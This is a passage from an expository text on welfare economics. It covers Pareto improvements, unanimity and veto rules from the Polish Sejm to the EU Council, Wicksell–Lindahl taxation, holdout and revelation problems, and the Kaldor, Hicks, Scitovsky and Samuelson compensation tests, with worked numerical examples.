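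Bierbrauer and colleagues prove that if no reform of one or two brackets would benefit everyone, then no small reform of any number of brackets would either.

They applied the tests to the Earned Income Tax Credit, which the United States introduced in 1975 to subsidize the earnings of low-income households with children. It cut tax rates by 10 percentage points on earnings up to $4,000 and raised them by 10 points between $4,000 and $8,000. The system that single parents faced before the reform failed the tests, so some reform could have benefited everyone. On plausible assumptions about how people respond to taxes, the actual reform did not benefit everyone, because it covered too narrow a range of incomes. The best reform would have extended to about $10,250. An expansion in 1979 moved in a direction that benefited everyone. For single people without children, the tests showed almost no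 room for improvement.

Congress therefore missed a Pareto improvement in 1975 while passing a reform that resembled one. But the people in this model care only about how much they consume and how hard they work. If some taxpayers resent subsidies for the poor, they might oppose the same reform even if it made everyone better off financially.

### Near-unanimous improvements that failed in Washington

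In *The Private Uses of Public Interests* (1998), the economist Joseph Stiglitz asked why governments struggle to make even changes that would hurt almost nobody. He had served on President Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers from 1993 to 1997, chairing it from 1995. Most of his examples are near-Pareto improvements, which benefit a large group at the expense of a small one.

One plan concerned dams run by public enterprises, which sold electricity well below the market price but often lacked the money to expand. The administration proposed to let private firms bid for the right to add capacity and sell the extra power at market prices. Existing customers would keep getting the same amount of power at the same price, but they still opposed the plan. Some may have hoped to get the extra power cheaply themselves. Stiglitz thinks the more important reason was that the reform would have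 exposed their subsidy to the public, and no government can bind its successors to keep paying a subsidy. He expected dairy farmers to resist for the same reason if the government offered them direct payments in return for giving up the rules that kept milk expensive.

A reform of Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste, came closer to success. Insurers were spending about 80% of their Superfund outlays on legal fees and only 12% on cleaning up, so there was a lot of money to save. Stiglitz and his colleagues negotiated a plan with environmentalists, businesses and insurers, and a House committee approved it by 40 votes to 3. But with the 1994 elections approaching, Bob Dole, who led the Republican minority in the Senate, stopped the bill because he didn't want to give Clinton a victory. After the Republicans won control of Congress, businesses held out for better terms,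 which led to a stalemate.

Stiglitz draws several explanations from such cases. People judge a reform by what it will lead to, and governments cannot make binding promises about that. Bargainers delay to look tough or to wait for a better moment. Politicians compete for a fixed number of seats, so a policy that benefits every voter can still harm one party. Most people cannot work out the effects of a complicated policy, so they suspect that any proposal from an opponent is a trick. Some reforms succeeded. Congress simplified pension rules for small firms with surprising ease, and the Treasury issued bonds that protect savers against inflation, though only after a long struggle inside the administration.

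His evidence comes from one insider who was explaining why other people had rejected plans that he favoured. The dam proposal was not a Pareto improvement by the definition used here, because the existing customers preferred the baseline. They may have been wrong about the plan's effects, but an adviser who wanted their consent would have had to convince them that they were. Dole, too, had a hypothetical reason to stop the Superfund bill, because he wanted his party to win.

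### Parliaments in which one member could say no

None of these reforms needed unanimous support, but laws in the large parliament of Poland–Lithuania, the Sejm, did. From the middle of the 17th century, any member could end the session by calling out "I do not allow!", which also cancelled every law the session had already passed. Defenders of this *liberum veto* reasoned that all noblemen were equal, so none could overrule another.

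The Sejm met about 150 times between 1573 and 1763. By the historian Jacek Jędruch's count, 53 of those sessions passed no laws, including 32 that were broken up by the veto, about a fifth of all sessions. That share understates the damage, because the period includes several decades before anyone used the veto to break up a session. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws.

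Very little opposition can produce such results. The chamber had about 170 deputies. If each had independently had a one in 700 chance of using the veto, about a fifth of all sessions would have collapsed. In practice, the vetoes were often organised. Russia and Prussia wanted to keep their neighbour weak, and they needed to bribe only one deputy, while under majority rule they would have needed to bribe dozens. Many historians count the veto among the main causes of the country's decline. A new constitution abolished it in 1791, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what remained of the country.

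The Council of the European Union has far fewer voters. Ministers from the 27 member states decide most matters by qualified majority, but sanctions, taxes and the admission of new members require unanimity. A government that abstains doesn't block a decision, so the requirement is close to the strong Pareto principle with a veto rule added. It applies only to governments, not to the 450 million people they represent.

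In July 2025 the Council adopted its eighteenth package of sanctions against Russia only after Slovakia, which wanted assurances about its gas supplies, dropped its veto. Hungary under Viktor Orbán objected most often in those years, and some decisions became easier after he lost office in 2026. The Council had needed a unanimous vote every six months to keep its sanctions in force, so the baseline was that they would lapse, and any government could threaten to let that happen. In June 2026, as ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) reports, the member states renewed them for twelve months for the first time, which halves the opportunities for such a threat.

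According to the same report, however, Bulgaria was blocking the next package of new sanctions. A month later, Greece and Austria were among the countries holding up the twenty-first package to protect national interests, according to a Greek report, Enikos' *ΕΕ* (2026), which adds that European governments could no longer use Orbán as an excuse. Diplomats had hoped that his departure would make agreement easier, Jozwiak writes in *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions*, but governments cut back the latest package as they argued over Russian fish, travel visas and an oil price cap.

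This is less surprising given the arithmetic. If one of the 27 governments always objects, the chance of agreement is zero. But even if that government becomes as cooperative as the others, and each has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all 27 accept is only 0.95²⁷, or 25%. Because one veto is enough to stop a decision, other governments that disliked a proposal could keep quiet while Hungary was using its veto.

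Hungary's new government also kept using the veto. It resisted Ukraine's application to join the EU, and in June 2026 the EU scaled back its timetable for the talks (Euronews, 2026, *EU scales back Ukraine's accession plans due to Hungarian resistance*). In October, after Ukraine had changed its rules on minority languages, Hungary unblocked half of the remaining negotiations and vetoed the rest (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*). Hungary could use its veto to obtain a change it wanted, but it still did not fully consent after getting that change.

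### Whether any improvements are left to find

In *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that searching for existing Pareto improvements is bound to fail. If everyone knew that a change would help somebody and hurt nobody, nobody would object and people would already have made it. If they haven't made a change, someone expects to lose from it, people don't know about it, or arranging it would cost too much.

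Economists usually treat such obstacles as inefficiencies that keep a society from the best outcomes it could reach. Calabresi treats them as ordinary costs. In his view, a society that cannot organise a deal is like one that has not invented an engine with less friction, because neither can have the improvement yet. He concludes that every society is always at a Pareto-optimal point, or will get there immediately, and that the Pareto criterion is therefore no general guide to what a society should do.

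On this view, Stiglitz's dam proposal failed because customers expected to lose from it and the government could not assure them otherwise. The tax reform that Congress missed in 1975 was unavailable because nobody had yet worked out which reform would benefit everyone.

Calabresi's conclusion is hard to refute, partly because he has defined his terms so that nothing could count against it. He treats whatever delays an improvement, explicitly including time lags, as one of the costs that made it infeasible. His argument is still a useful warning. If someone claims that a change would benefit everybody, and it has been on offer for years, we should find out who has been resisting it and why.

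Calabresi accepts that people keep learning things and that new knowledge makes new improvements possible. He thinks it can be worth paying economists to look for changes that would suit everyone, just as it can be worth paying inventors. He denies only that such changes are available before somebody has discovered them and found a way to carry them out. If knowledge grows steadily, a group that decides by unanimity can keep making changes, though no faster than its members can discover them and persuade one another to accept them.

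The neighbours of the smoking factory could raise only £20 a week, which was not enough for a £30 filter. If an engineer invents one that costs £15, they can pay for it, and both they and the firm will agree to the change. Calabresi adds that innovation usually makes somebody worse off. Here, the maker of the £30 filter may lose customers to the new one, and if his preferences count, support for the change is no longer unanimous.

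## Building packages that everyone accepts

Suppose the £15 filter costs the maker of the £30 one £3 a week in lost business. After paying for the new filter, the neighbours have £5 left of their £20 a week. If they give him £4 of it, he gains £1, they keep £1, and nobody has a reason to object any longer.

Payments like this add a new option without changing people's preferences among the original ones. Cleo still prefers S to Q. But she may prefer Q with 50 euros to S, and Ana and Ben may prefer paying her 50 euros to going without Q. If so, Q with the payment is a Pareto improvement on S. Nobody has to compare Cleo's loss with the others' gains, because each person only has to judge which of the two options they prefer. But Cleo must actually be paid. If Ana and Ben could pay her but don't, she gets Q without the money, which she would have vetoed.

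### Voting on spending and taxes together

Knut Wicksell applied this idea to government budgets in 1896. Parliaments often vote separately on what to spend and whom to tax, so a majority can approve a project and leave other people to pay for it. Wicksell wanted parliament to vote on each new item of spending together with the taxes that would fund it. Under his procedure, the government and the parties keep proposing packages that vary the amount of the public good and the division of its cost, until one wins enough votes (Shibata 2005, *Separating and Combining Fiscal Functions*).

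Wicksell reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost will leave everybody with a gain. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas 2023) quotes him as adding that failure to find such a division would be the "sole possible" proof that the project was not worth the sacrifice. He was a radical who wanted free public schooling and votes for all, and he expected his rule to make the state larger. He thought people would stop fighting useful projects once they knew they would never pay more than their own representatives had accepted. Wagner, in *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*, credits him with making the Pareto principle applicable to the state, which Pareto had not thought possible. Wicksell was more modest in *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958), the English version of his essay, where he calls his proposal less a new principle than a method for achieving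 whatever justice is attainable.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, Wicksell would accept a majority of three quarters or seven eighths instead of full unanimity, knowing that this gave up the guarantee that nobody would pay for activities they were unwilling to support. Full unanimity would let one voter block what nearly everyone wanted, and a veto "invites blackmail" (Filoso 2026, *The Impossible Unanimity*). Thomas reports that Wicksell counted obstruction by a minority with a veto among the enemies of just taxation, along with accidental majorities and the excessive influence of the rich.

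Relaxing the unanimity requirement slightly makes agreement much easier. If each of the EU's 27 governments has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept is only 25%, but the chance that at least 24 accept (just over seven eighths) is 96%.

Wicksell also exempted spending that the state already owed to third parties from the unanimity rule, since a vote on it could have only one result. He held that consent makes taxes just only if people's property and incomes are already just, because it would be absurd to speak of "a just part of an unjust whole". He therefore wanted confiscatory inheritance taxes. But rich people would vote against those, as Filoso points out, so the rule could never produce the starting point that Wicksell thought it needed. A value sceptic can't say which starting point is just, so she faces the choice of baseline again.

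### Dividing the cost by benefit

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are considering a road that costs 90 euros. Ana would pay at most 60 euros for it, Ben at most 40 and Cleo at most 20.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the road | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Gain if each pays 30 | 30 | 10 | −10 | 30 |
| Tax in proportion to benefit | 45 | 30 | 15 | 90 |
| Gain with those taxes | 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 |

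With equal taxes, Cleo loses 10 euros and votes against the road. If each person instead pays three quarters of what the road is worth to her, all three gain. This is the same as keeping the equal taxes and having Ana give Cleo 15 euros. Charging people in proportion to what a project is worth to them works for any project that is worth more in total than it costs, because everyone then pays less than the project is worth to her.

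This is a simple case of the division by benefit that Wicksell's student Erik Lindahl worked out in 1919. Lindahl's version also determines how much to buy. Suppose that street lamps cost 30 euros each, and that the *n*th lamp is worth 60/*n* euros to Ana, 40/*n* to Ben and 20/*n* to Cleo. If Ana pays 15 euros per lamp, Ben 10 and Cleo 5, they cover the price. Each of them values the fourth lamp at exactly what they pay for it and a fifth at less, so all three want to stop at four.

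Those prices work only if people don't try to cut their own payments. Ana pays 60 euros for the four lamps. She wouldn't want everyone to halve their payment, because she would save 30 euros but lose two lamps worth 35 to her. If she alone halved her payment, she would save 30 euros and lose only one lamp, worth 15. Roemer and Silvestre (2023), in *Kant and Lindahl*, show that the Wicksell–Lindahl approach is fundamentally equivalent to one in which people contribute voluntarily and follow a rule inspired by Kant: each asks whether they would want everybody to change their contributions in the same proportion. A value sceptic has no general reason to ask that, since the relevant question by her own preferences is what happens if she alone pays less.

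Shibata points out that public projects change people's earnings as well as their taxes, which creates another difficulty even if everyone votes honestly. Ferry crews usually oppose a bridge across their channel, even if it is worth more to them as travellers than they would pay for it in tax. Suppose the road is still worth 20 euros to Cleo as a traveller but reduces her ferry income by 25 euros. She would oppose it even if she paid no tax. A package can still win her over, because the road is worth 95 euros in total after subtracting her lost income and costs only 90 to build. Ana could pay 58 euros and Ben 39, with 90 going to the builders and 7 to Cleo. Ana and Cleo would then gain 2 euros each, and Ben 1.

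The payment and the road have to be in the same package. If Cleo is paid before she commits to the road, she has every reason to keep the money and vote no. If the road is built first, Ana and Ben have no reason to pay her. The economist Richard Musgrave, who helped bring Wicksell's essay to English readers, thought that redistribution could not win unanimous support and wanted a separate branch of government to carry it out by majority decision. Shibata answers that people can agree unanimously to a transfer if it is the price of something they want.

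### Understated benefits and holdouts

Dividing by benefit requires knowing the benefits, and only Ana knows what the road is worth to her. If her tax depends on what she declares, she can lower it by declaring less. The table shows what happens if Ana, Ben or both understate their benefit by 20 euros while Cleo stays honest.

| | Declared total | Taxes (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Gains (Ana, Ben, Cleo) |
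|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 120 | 45, 30, 15 | 15, 10, 5 |
| Ana declares 40 | 100 | 36, 36, 18 | 24, 4, 2 |
| Ben declares 20 | 100 | 54, 18, 18 | 6, 22, 2 |
| Ana and Ben both understate | 80 | no road | 0, 0, 0 |

Ana and Ben each gain by understating if the other is honest. But if both understate, the declared total falls to 80 euros, which is less than the road's cost, and the road isn't built. If Ana knew that Ben was going to understate, she would do better to be honest, since she would gain 6 euros instead of nothing. So each wants to convince the other that he or she will understate regardless, and both may succeed.

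Under Wicksell's procedure, people vote on packages instead of declaring their benefits, but they can still vote tactically. Ana can vote against taxes of 45, 30 and 15 euros, hoping that the next package will be 36, 36 and 18. Shibata takes for granted that Wicksell assumed people would not do this. Without that assumption, failure to agree no longer proves that a project is worthless. The voters could reject every package for the road, for example, even though it is worth 120 euros.

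A veto can cause trouble even when everyone knows all the benefits. Cleo can refuse to sign until the others pay for the whole road and also give her 9 euros. Ana and Ben would then pay 99 euros together for something worth 100 to them, so they would still gain 1 euro by accepting. But all three can try this, and if each demands nearly all of the road's 30-euro surplus, their demands add up to almost 90 euros.

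### Why larger groups do worse

Three people who know one another may get past these problems, but a theorem in Mailath and Postlewaite's *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990) is discouraging for large groups. Economists had often relied on the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome. Mailath and Postlewaite considered a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person alone knows what she would gain or lose. They showed that as the group grows, the chance that it goes ahead with a worthwhile project tends to zero. This can happen even when everyone knows that the project is worthwhile.

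Suppose a road costs 30 euros per head, and each person has an even chance of valuing it at 80 euros or at 20, independently of everyone else. In a large group, the road is worth about 50 euros per head, so the group should almost certainly build it.

1. People who value the road at 20 euros will refuse to pay more than 20.
2. People who value it at 80 euros can say that they value it at 20. One person's answer hardly affects the decision, so they will not pay much more than 20 either.
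3. The group therefore collects little more than 20 euros per head, and the road costs 30.

The organisers can get more out of people only by making each answer matter, for instance by threatening to cancel the road if too many people say 20. We can work out how far this helps. Let *L* be the chance of getting the road if a given person says 20, and *L* + *D* the chance if she says 80. Someone who values it at 20 will pay at most 20*L* on average. Someone who values it at 80 will pay at most 80*D* more than that, because this is what the extra chance is worth to her. Since the two types are equally common, the organisers can expect to collect no more than

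20*L* + 40*D*

per head, while the expected cost per head is

30 × (*L* + *D*/2) = 30*L* + 15*D*.

The money is enough only if *L* is at most 2.5*D*, so the overall chance of building the road, *L* + *D*/2, is at most 3*D*. In a group of *n* people, *D* averages at most about 0.8/√*n*, which is its value in a simple majority vote. The chance of building the road is therefore at most about 24% with 100 people, 2.4% with 10,000 and 0.24% with a million.

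The theorem depends on several assumptions, which in plain terms are these:

- Each person knows what the project is worth to her, nobody else does, and one person's value gives no clue to another's.
- People report and vote in whatever way serves them best.
- Anyone may refuse a package that would leave her worse off.
- The group has to cover the cost itself, and the cost rises with the size of the group.
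- Nobody can keep those who don't pay from using the project.

Changing one of the theorem's assumptions can change its result. If the road cost 3,000 euros however many people used it, any group of 150 or more could pay for it with a flat charge of 20 euros each, which nobody would refuse. If neighbours tend to value the road alike, organisers can check each person's answer against their neighbours' answers and design payments that make lying unprofitable. But the theorem does not assume that negotiation is slow or expensive, so faster or cheaper negotiation, including by AI agents, would not by itself change the result.

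Here a package exists that everyone would prefer to the baseline, but people's incentives to hide their preferences keep the group from finding it. This differs from the coin-toss calculations for large groups, where unanimity failed because somebody really did prefer the baseline.

### What the remedies cost

Wicksell's own remedy, the qualified majority, works against a lone holdout but not when many people understate how much they value a project. If 100 people vote on an equal tax of 30 euros for the road, about half will oppose it because they value the road at only 20. A three-quarters majority can still pass the road by charging 25 people 120 euros each and everyone else nothing. This passes by 75 votes to 25, but even people who value the road at 80 euros lose 40 if they have to pay, so an adviser can't tell the 25 that the package gives them what they want. A majority could pass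 a road worth less than its cost in the same way.

This danger is the main argument for keeping a full veto over taxes in the EU. Heinemann, an economist at the ZEW research centre, defends the veto on Wicksell's grounds. He accepts that unanimity takes more time, effort and skill, but thinks only unanimity can guarantee that a new tax measure benefits every member state and is not "part of a selfish majority agenda". American practice is closer to Wicksell's qualified majorities. Filoso counts 16 states that require more than a simple majority to raise taxes. California requires two thirds, and Arkansas three quarters. But legislators under these rules vote on a tax separately from the spending it will fund, whereas Wicksell wanted them to vote on both together.

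Economists have also designed mechanisms in which no one gains by lying. The best-known family is named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. In one version, each person pays only the part of the cost that the other people's declared benefits don't cover. For the 90-euro road, Ben and Cleo declare 60 euros between them, so Ana pays 30. Ben pays 10, because Ana and Cleo declare 80. Cleo pays nothing, because the other two declare 100. No one can lower her own payment for the road by lying, because it depends on what the others declare. If Ana declares 40 instead of 60, she still pays 30. If she declares less than 30, the road, which is worth 60 to her, isn't built.

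But the three payments add up to only 40 euros, which leaves the road 50 euros short. If outsiders make up the difference, their preferences count too, and they may object. If Ana, Ben and Cleo make it up themselves, their own reports can affect their payments again, and they may gain by lying. Ana and Ben could also cheat together by both declaring 90, in which case neither would pay anything.

These gaps reflect broader limits on what such designs can do. Filoso cites a result by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont that no rule for public goods can always choose efficiently, make honesty each person's best policy and balance its budget. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite found a similar limit for private trade. If a buyer and a seller each have a private valuation and either can walk away, no mechanism can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money.

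A government can avoid the problem by having an assessor estimate what the road is worth to each person and charging them accordingly, without needing their consent. If the estimates are right, Ana, Ben and Cleo all gain. But if the assessor puts Cleo's benefit at 40 euros instead of 20, her share of the cost rises to about 26 euros and she loses 6. Governments use a similar method when they buy land for a railway by compulsory purchase, which stops one owner from holding out for a very high price. They usually pay the market price, but an owner who has not put her house up for sale probably values it at more than that. Anyone who can force a sale also has less reason to find out how much the owners would lose.

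A toll preserves consent, but it only works for things people can be kept from using, so it can't fund clean air or national defence, which people get whether or not they pay. In the larger group, the half who value the road at 80 euros would pay a toll of 65, which would raise about 32.50 euros per head across the whole group. That covers the cost, and nobody loses. The other half would have to stay off the road, even though letting them use it might cost nothing. The toll road is a Pareto improvement on having no road, but it is not Pareto-optimal.

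### Consent as a test

James Buchanan came across Wicksell's essay in 1948 and translated part of it. By his own account, quoted in Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, he learned from it that economists should stop advising an imaginary despot. Buchanan (1959), in *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy*, argued that an economist who thinks she has found a Pareto improvement should instead present it as a hypothesis that everyone concerned will prefer the package to what they have, because she cannot observe their preferences directly. They confirm the hypothesis by agreeing to the package, and if they refuse, she has to revise it or drop it.

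Buchanan therefore insisted that the losers actually be compensated. If they receive nothing, they have no offer to accept or refuse, and the economist can't find out whether the gains outweigh the losses. He didn't base this on the idea that existing incomes deserve protection. His approach suits a value sceptic, who can treat the proposal as a prediction about what people will choose.

But the test is much better at confirming a proposal than at refuting one, because people may refuse a package they like in the hope of a better one. Buchanan was willing to ignore unreasonable refusals and accept less than complete agreement. An economist who does this has to decide which refusals are tactical, which requires the kind of judgement about other people's preferences that the test was meant to avoid. The difficulty grows with the number of people she asks. Under the conditions of Mailath and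 Postlewaite's theorem, a very large group will almost always fail to agree, whether or not the project is worth having, so she learns very little from its refusal.

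## Compensation that could be paid but is not

Twenty years before Buchanan insisted on real compensation, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed doing without it. A compensation test approves a change if the gainers could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Nobody can hold out for a better deal, because the change doesn't need anyone's consent.

There are two versions, which Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace to separate papers:

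- **Kaldor test (1939):** a change passes if the gainers could afterwards compensate the losers in full and still be better off than before.
- **Hicks test (1940):** a change passes if the losers could not beforehand bribe the gainers to give it up. A bribe counts only if it would leave somebody better off than the change would, and nobody worse off.

Suppose Q is worth 80 euros to Ana and Ben together, and that Cleo would pay at most 50 euros to stop it or accept 50 to put up with it. Q passes the Kaldor test, because Ana and Ben could give Cleo 50 euros and still gain 30. It also passes the Hicks test, because Cleo would have to offer them at least 80 euros to drop it.

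### The repeal of the Corn Laws

The Corn Laws taxed imported grain, which kept bread expensive and landowners' rents high until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Economists had long approved of the repeal, but in 1938 Roy Harrod pointed out that it had hurt the landowners. An economist who followed Robbins in refusing to weigh one person's gain against another's loss therefore could not recommend it. Because almost every policy hurts somebody, Harrod concluded that Robbins's view would leave the economist as an adviser "completely stultified". HET Website's *The Paretian System* quotes this passage and Robbins's 1981 answer, in which he said he would defend the repeal by pointing to wider markets and greater liberty of choice, without claiming that it had raised total utility.

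Kaldor thought economists could defend the repeal without weighing anyone's satisfaction. They only had to show that the rest of the community would still be better off than before if the landowners received full compensation. He wrote that whether the landowners should in fact receive it was a political question on which an economist "could hardly pronounce an opinion" (quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law).

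Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, explained why this seemed an advance. He compared an economist who judges a whole economy by people's satisfaction to someone who has to take a temperature with thousands of thermometers, all working on different principles. The economist has to weight the readings to combine them, and equal weights are "just one possible system of weights like the rest". Kaldor's test seemed to need no weights. A landowner needs enough compensation to return him to where he was on his own scale of preferences, and what a bread buyer could pay depends only on hers.

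This reasoning applies to repeal with compensation, which would have been a Pareto improvement on the Corn Laws, but not to repeal alone, which is what Parliament enacted. An adviser could have recommended repeal with compensation to a landowner as something he would prefer. For repeal alone, the adviser could only tell him that other people had become rich enough to compensate him, which gives a landowner who wants his rents no reason to support it.

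Hicks was uneasy about leaving losers uncompensated. Reformers had usually won without compensating anyone, he wrote, and progress had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He thought no principle for deciding who should get compensation could be generally acceptable, since people's interests conflict over it. But he urged economists to consider each reform together with some measure to compensate the losers, and to count any output lost because of that measure. Taxes that fund compensation can discourage work, for example. He expected that many reforms with small gains would then not be worth making.

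A more cautious defence is that the test only identifies what is economically possible and leaves the decision to politicians. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, also thinks it is best regarded as a test of efficiency. A value sceptic can accept this, because whether the gainers could compensate the losers is a question of fact, but the answer is then not enough to decide what to do.

### The apples and pears

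In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that the Kaldor test can give contradictory results. Just and colleagues reproduce a simple example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Ana and Ben both prefer more fruit to less, and both prefer one apple and one pear to two of the same fruit.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| S | 2 apples | 1 pear |
| T | 1 apple | 2 pears |
| T, if Ben gave Ana a pear | 1 apple, 1 pear | 1 pear |
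| S, if Ana gave Ben an apple | 1 apple | 1 apple, 1 pear |

In a move from S to T, Ben gains a pear and Ana loses an apple. Ben could give Ana one of his pears, which would leave her with an apple and a pear. She prefers that to the two apples she had in S, and Ben would still have one pear, as he did in S. So T passes the Kaldor test.

The move from T to S also passes the test. Ana gains an apple and Ben loses a pear, but Ana could give Ben an apple. He would then have one of each fruit, which he prefers to the two pears he had in T, and Ana would still have one apple, as she did in T. A government that followed the test without requiring compensation could move back and forth between S and T forever and count every move as an improvement.

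The contradiction arises because the test compares the actual division of one stock of fruit with every possible division of the other, and both S and T divide their fruit badly. The contradiction disappears if people actually hand over the compensation. Once Ben has given Ana a pear in T, she will refuse to go back to S.

Neither move passes the Hicks test here, since in each case the loser could persuade the gainer to forgo it by offering a piece of fruit. But the test gives contradictory results in other cases. Suppose a proposed change takes 100 euros from Ana and gives them to Ben. To persuade Ben to forgo it, Ana would have to give him the full 100, which would leave them both exactly where the change would. Since she can't do better than that, the transfer passes the test. A transfer of the same 100 euros back to Ana passes for the same reason.

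Just and colleagues argue that such reversals hardly matter in practice. With fixed production possibilities, they find reversals only when a good is inferior, meaning that people want less of it as they get richer. If no good is inferior, a reversal requires a change that lets the economy produce more of some combinations of goods but less of others. They also note that S and T are both wasteful. If the same land can grow either fruit, Ana can replace one of her apples with a pear in S and have one of each, without making Ben worse off. He can do the same in T. After these changes, neither outcome passes the test against the other.

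This removes the contradiction, but the test no longer helps anyone choose between the improved S and the improved T, because the first is still better for Ana and the second is still better for Ben.

### Stricter tests

Scitovsky proposed a double test. A change from S to T passes if people could redistribute what they have in T so that everyone prefers the result to S, and could not redistribute what they have in S so that everyone prefers the result to T. The change must therefore pass both the Kaldor test and the Hicks test. The double test leaves S and T unranked in the fruit example and approves neither of the 100-euro transfers.

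The double test never ranks two options in both directions, but Gorman (1955) proved in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* that it can give inconsistent judgements among three or more. The table gives an example with three plans, each of which allows one redistribution. As before, the numbers show only each person's ranking of the results.

| Plan | Result for Ana and Ben | Result if they redistributed |
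|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 5 | 4 and 4 |
| Y | 3 and 3 | 6 and 2 |
| Z | 5 and 1 | 2 and 6 |

1. X passes over Y. Redistribution under X would give 4 and 4, which both prefer to 3 and 3. Y cannot offer both of them something better than 1 and 5, because Ben never gets more than 3.
2. Y passes over Z. Redistribution under Y would give 6 and 2, which both prefer to 5 and 1. Z cannot improve on 3 and 3 for both, because one of them always gets less than 3.
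3. Z passes over X. Redistribution under Z would give 2 and 6, which both prefer to 1 and 5. X cannot improve on 5 and 1 for both, because Ana never gets more than 4.

Whichever plan the two choose, another one passes the double test against it.

In 1950 Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter test, under which T is better than S only if, for every way of dividing what is available in S, there is a way of dividing what is available in T that everyone prefers. The test's rankings can't be circular, but it often leaves options unranked, including all three plans. It also usually can't rank a change that brings more of one good and less of another.

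Even a change that passes Samuelson's test can ruin somebody. Suppose a better harvest yields two apples and two pears, and Ben takes all of it. S had only two apples and one pear, so for any division of those goods between Ana and Ben, sharing the extra pear could make both better off. The change therefore passes, although Ana goes from two apples to nothing. Samuelson's test removes the contradictions, but an adviser still has no reason to offer Ana for accepting the change.

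### How much a euro counts

Economists who evaluate real projects usually estimate the most each gainer would pay for the change and the least each loser would accept, rather than working out possible redistributions. They then subtract the losers' total from the gainers'. If the result is positive, they infer that the gainers could compensate the losers.

Tuzet objects that weighing benefits against costs in this way brings back the interpersonal comparisons that Pareto had excluded. He also considers the reply that the gainers could fully compensate the losers, as judged by the losers' own preferences, and still prefer the change. This reply works if the question is only whether compensation is possible. But if officials go ahead because the total is positive, and nobody pays, they have chosen to give every euro the same weight, whoever would pay it, and have let one person's euros outweigh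 another's.

Suppose, as economists often do, that a person's utility is the logarithm of her income. One more euro then adds 1/income to her utility, so for small changes

amount she would pay = income × gain in utility.

Someone with an income of 200,000 euros would pay 2,000 for a gain of 0.01 units of utility, and someone with an income of 20,000 would pay 200. When officials add up euros, they therefore count a unit of utility for the richer person ten times as much as a unit for the poorer one. Suppose a new flight path moves noise from one rich household to nine poor ones, and each household gains or loses 0.01 units. The rich household's gain counts as 2,000 euros and the poor households' losses count as 1,800 in total, so the flight path passes.

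A value sceptic may reply that nobody can observe these units of utility, so she doesn't accept that the nine households lose more than the one gains. Her position is consistent, but it doesn't support the flight path either. Hicks's objection that equal weights are only one possible system also applies to weighting every euro equally.

Adding up gains and losses in money still requires choosing a baseline. The neighbours of the smoking factory would want more money to accept smoke than they could pay to be rid of it, so a move from smoky to clean air fails the compensation test, and so does a move from clean to smoky air.

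### A transfer that gains money in both directions

In 1974 the economist Robin Boadway showed that these totals can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose Ana and Ben have 96 crates of apples and 96 crates of pears between them. Whatever the prices, Ana spends three quarters of her money on apples and Ben spends three quarters of his on pears. At first Ana is rich, so apples cost 9 euros a crate and pears cost 4. Then the government transfers most of her wealth to Ben, and the price of apples falls to 4 euros while the price of pears rises to 9.

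| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Crates before the transfer | 92 apples, 69 pears | 4 apples, 27 pears |
| Crates after the transfer | 27 apples, 4 pears | 69 apples, 92 pears |
| Value of those crates at the new prices | 144 | 1,104 |
| Money needed at the new prices to be as well off as before | 736 | 216 |
| Gain | −592 | 888 |

The gains add up to 296 euros, although there is no more fruit than before. If the government then reverses the transfer, Ana and Ben swap places in the calculation and the total is again 296 euros. Both divisions are Pareto-optimal and use the same stock, so the Kaldor test ranks neither above the other.

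The 296 euros come from the change in prices. Ana's old crates would cost 989 euros at the new prices, but she could be just as well off with 736 by buying more apples, which are now cheap, and fewer pears. She would save 253 euros, and Ben could save 43 in a similar way, for a total of 296. But they can't both do this, because there aren't enough apples.

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proved in 1990 that Boadway's example is typical. When a society moves from one efficient state to another, or back again, the total is never negative, and it is generally positive if relative prices change and people respond by buying different things. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law concludes that the total is a less consistent guide than the Kaldor test, since it gives contradictory results whenever that test does and in other cases too.

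The defence by Just and colleagues doesn't cover this problem, which they mention in a footnote as a separate concern. Neither fruit is inferior in this example, and the stock is fixed. Their proof assumes that people pay in one good and keep what they have of the other, but here people value their gains at market prices that the change has moved.

Adding up gains and losses in money is consistent if relative prices stay the same, or if everyone has the same tastes and buys goods in the same proportions at every income. A footbridge hardly affects any prices, so Boadway's objection matters little there. It matters more for the repeal of the Corn Laws, which was meant to change the price of bread.

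### Income weights in official guidance

Some governments let their analysts count a pound or a dollar for more when it goes to a poor person. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which sets out how British officials should appraise public spending, gives a formula for the weight of an income group:

weight = (median income in the country / median income in the group)^1.3.

A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group with twice the median gets about 0.4. A gain or loss to a household with an income of 20,000 counts about 20 times as much as the same amount to a household with an income of 200,000, which is enough to reverse the conclusion about the flight path. Officials who use the weights must show the unweighted figures alongside the weighted ones.

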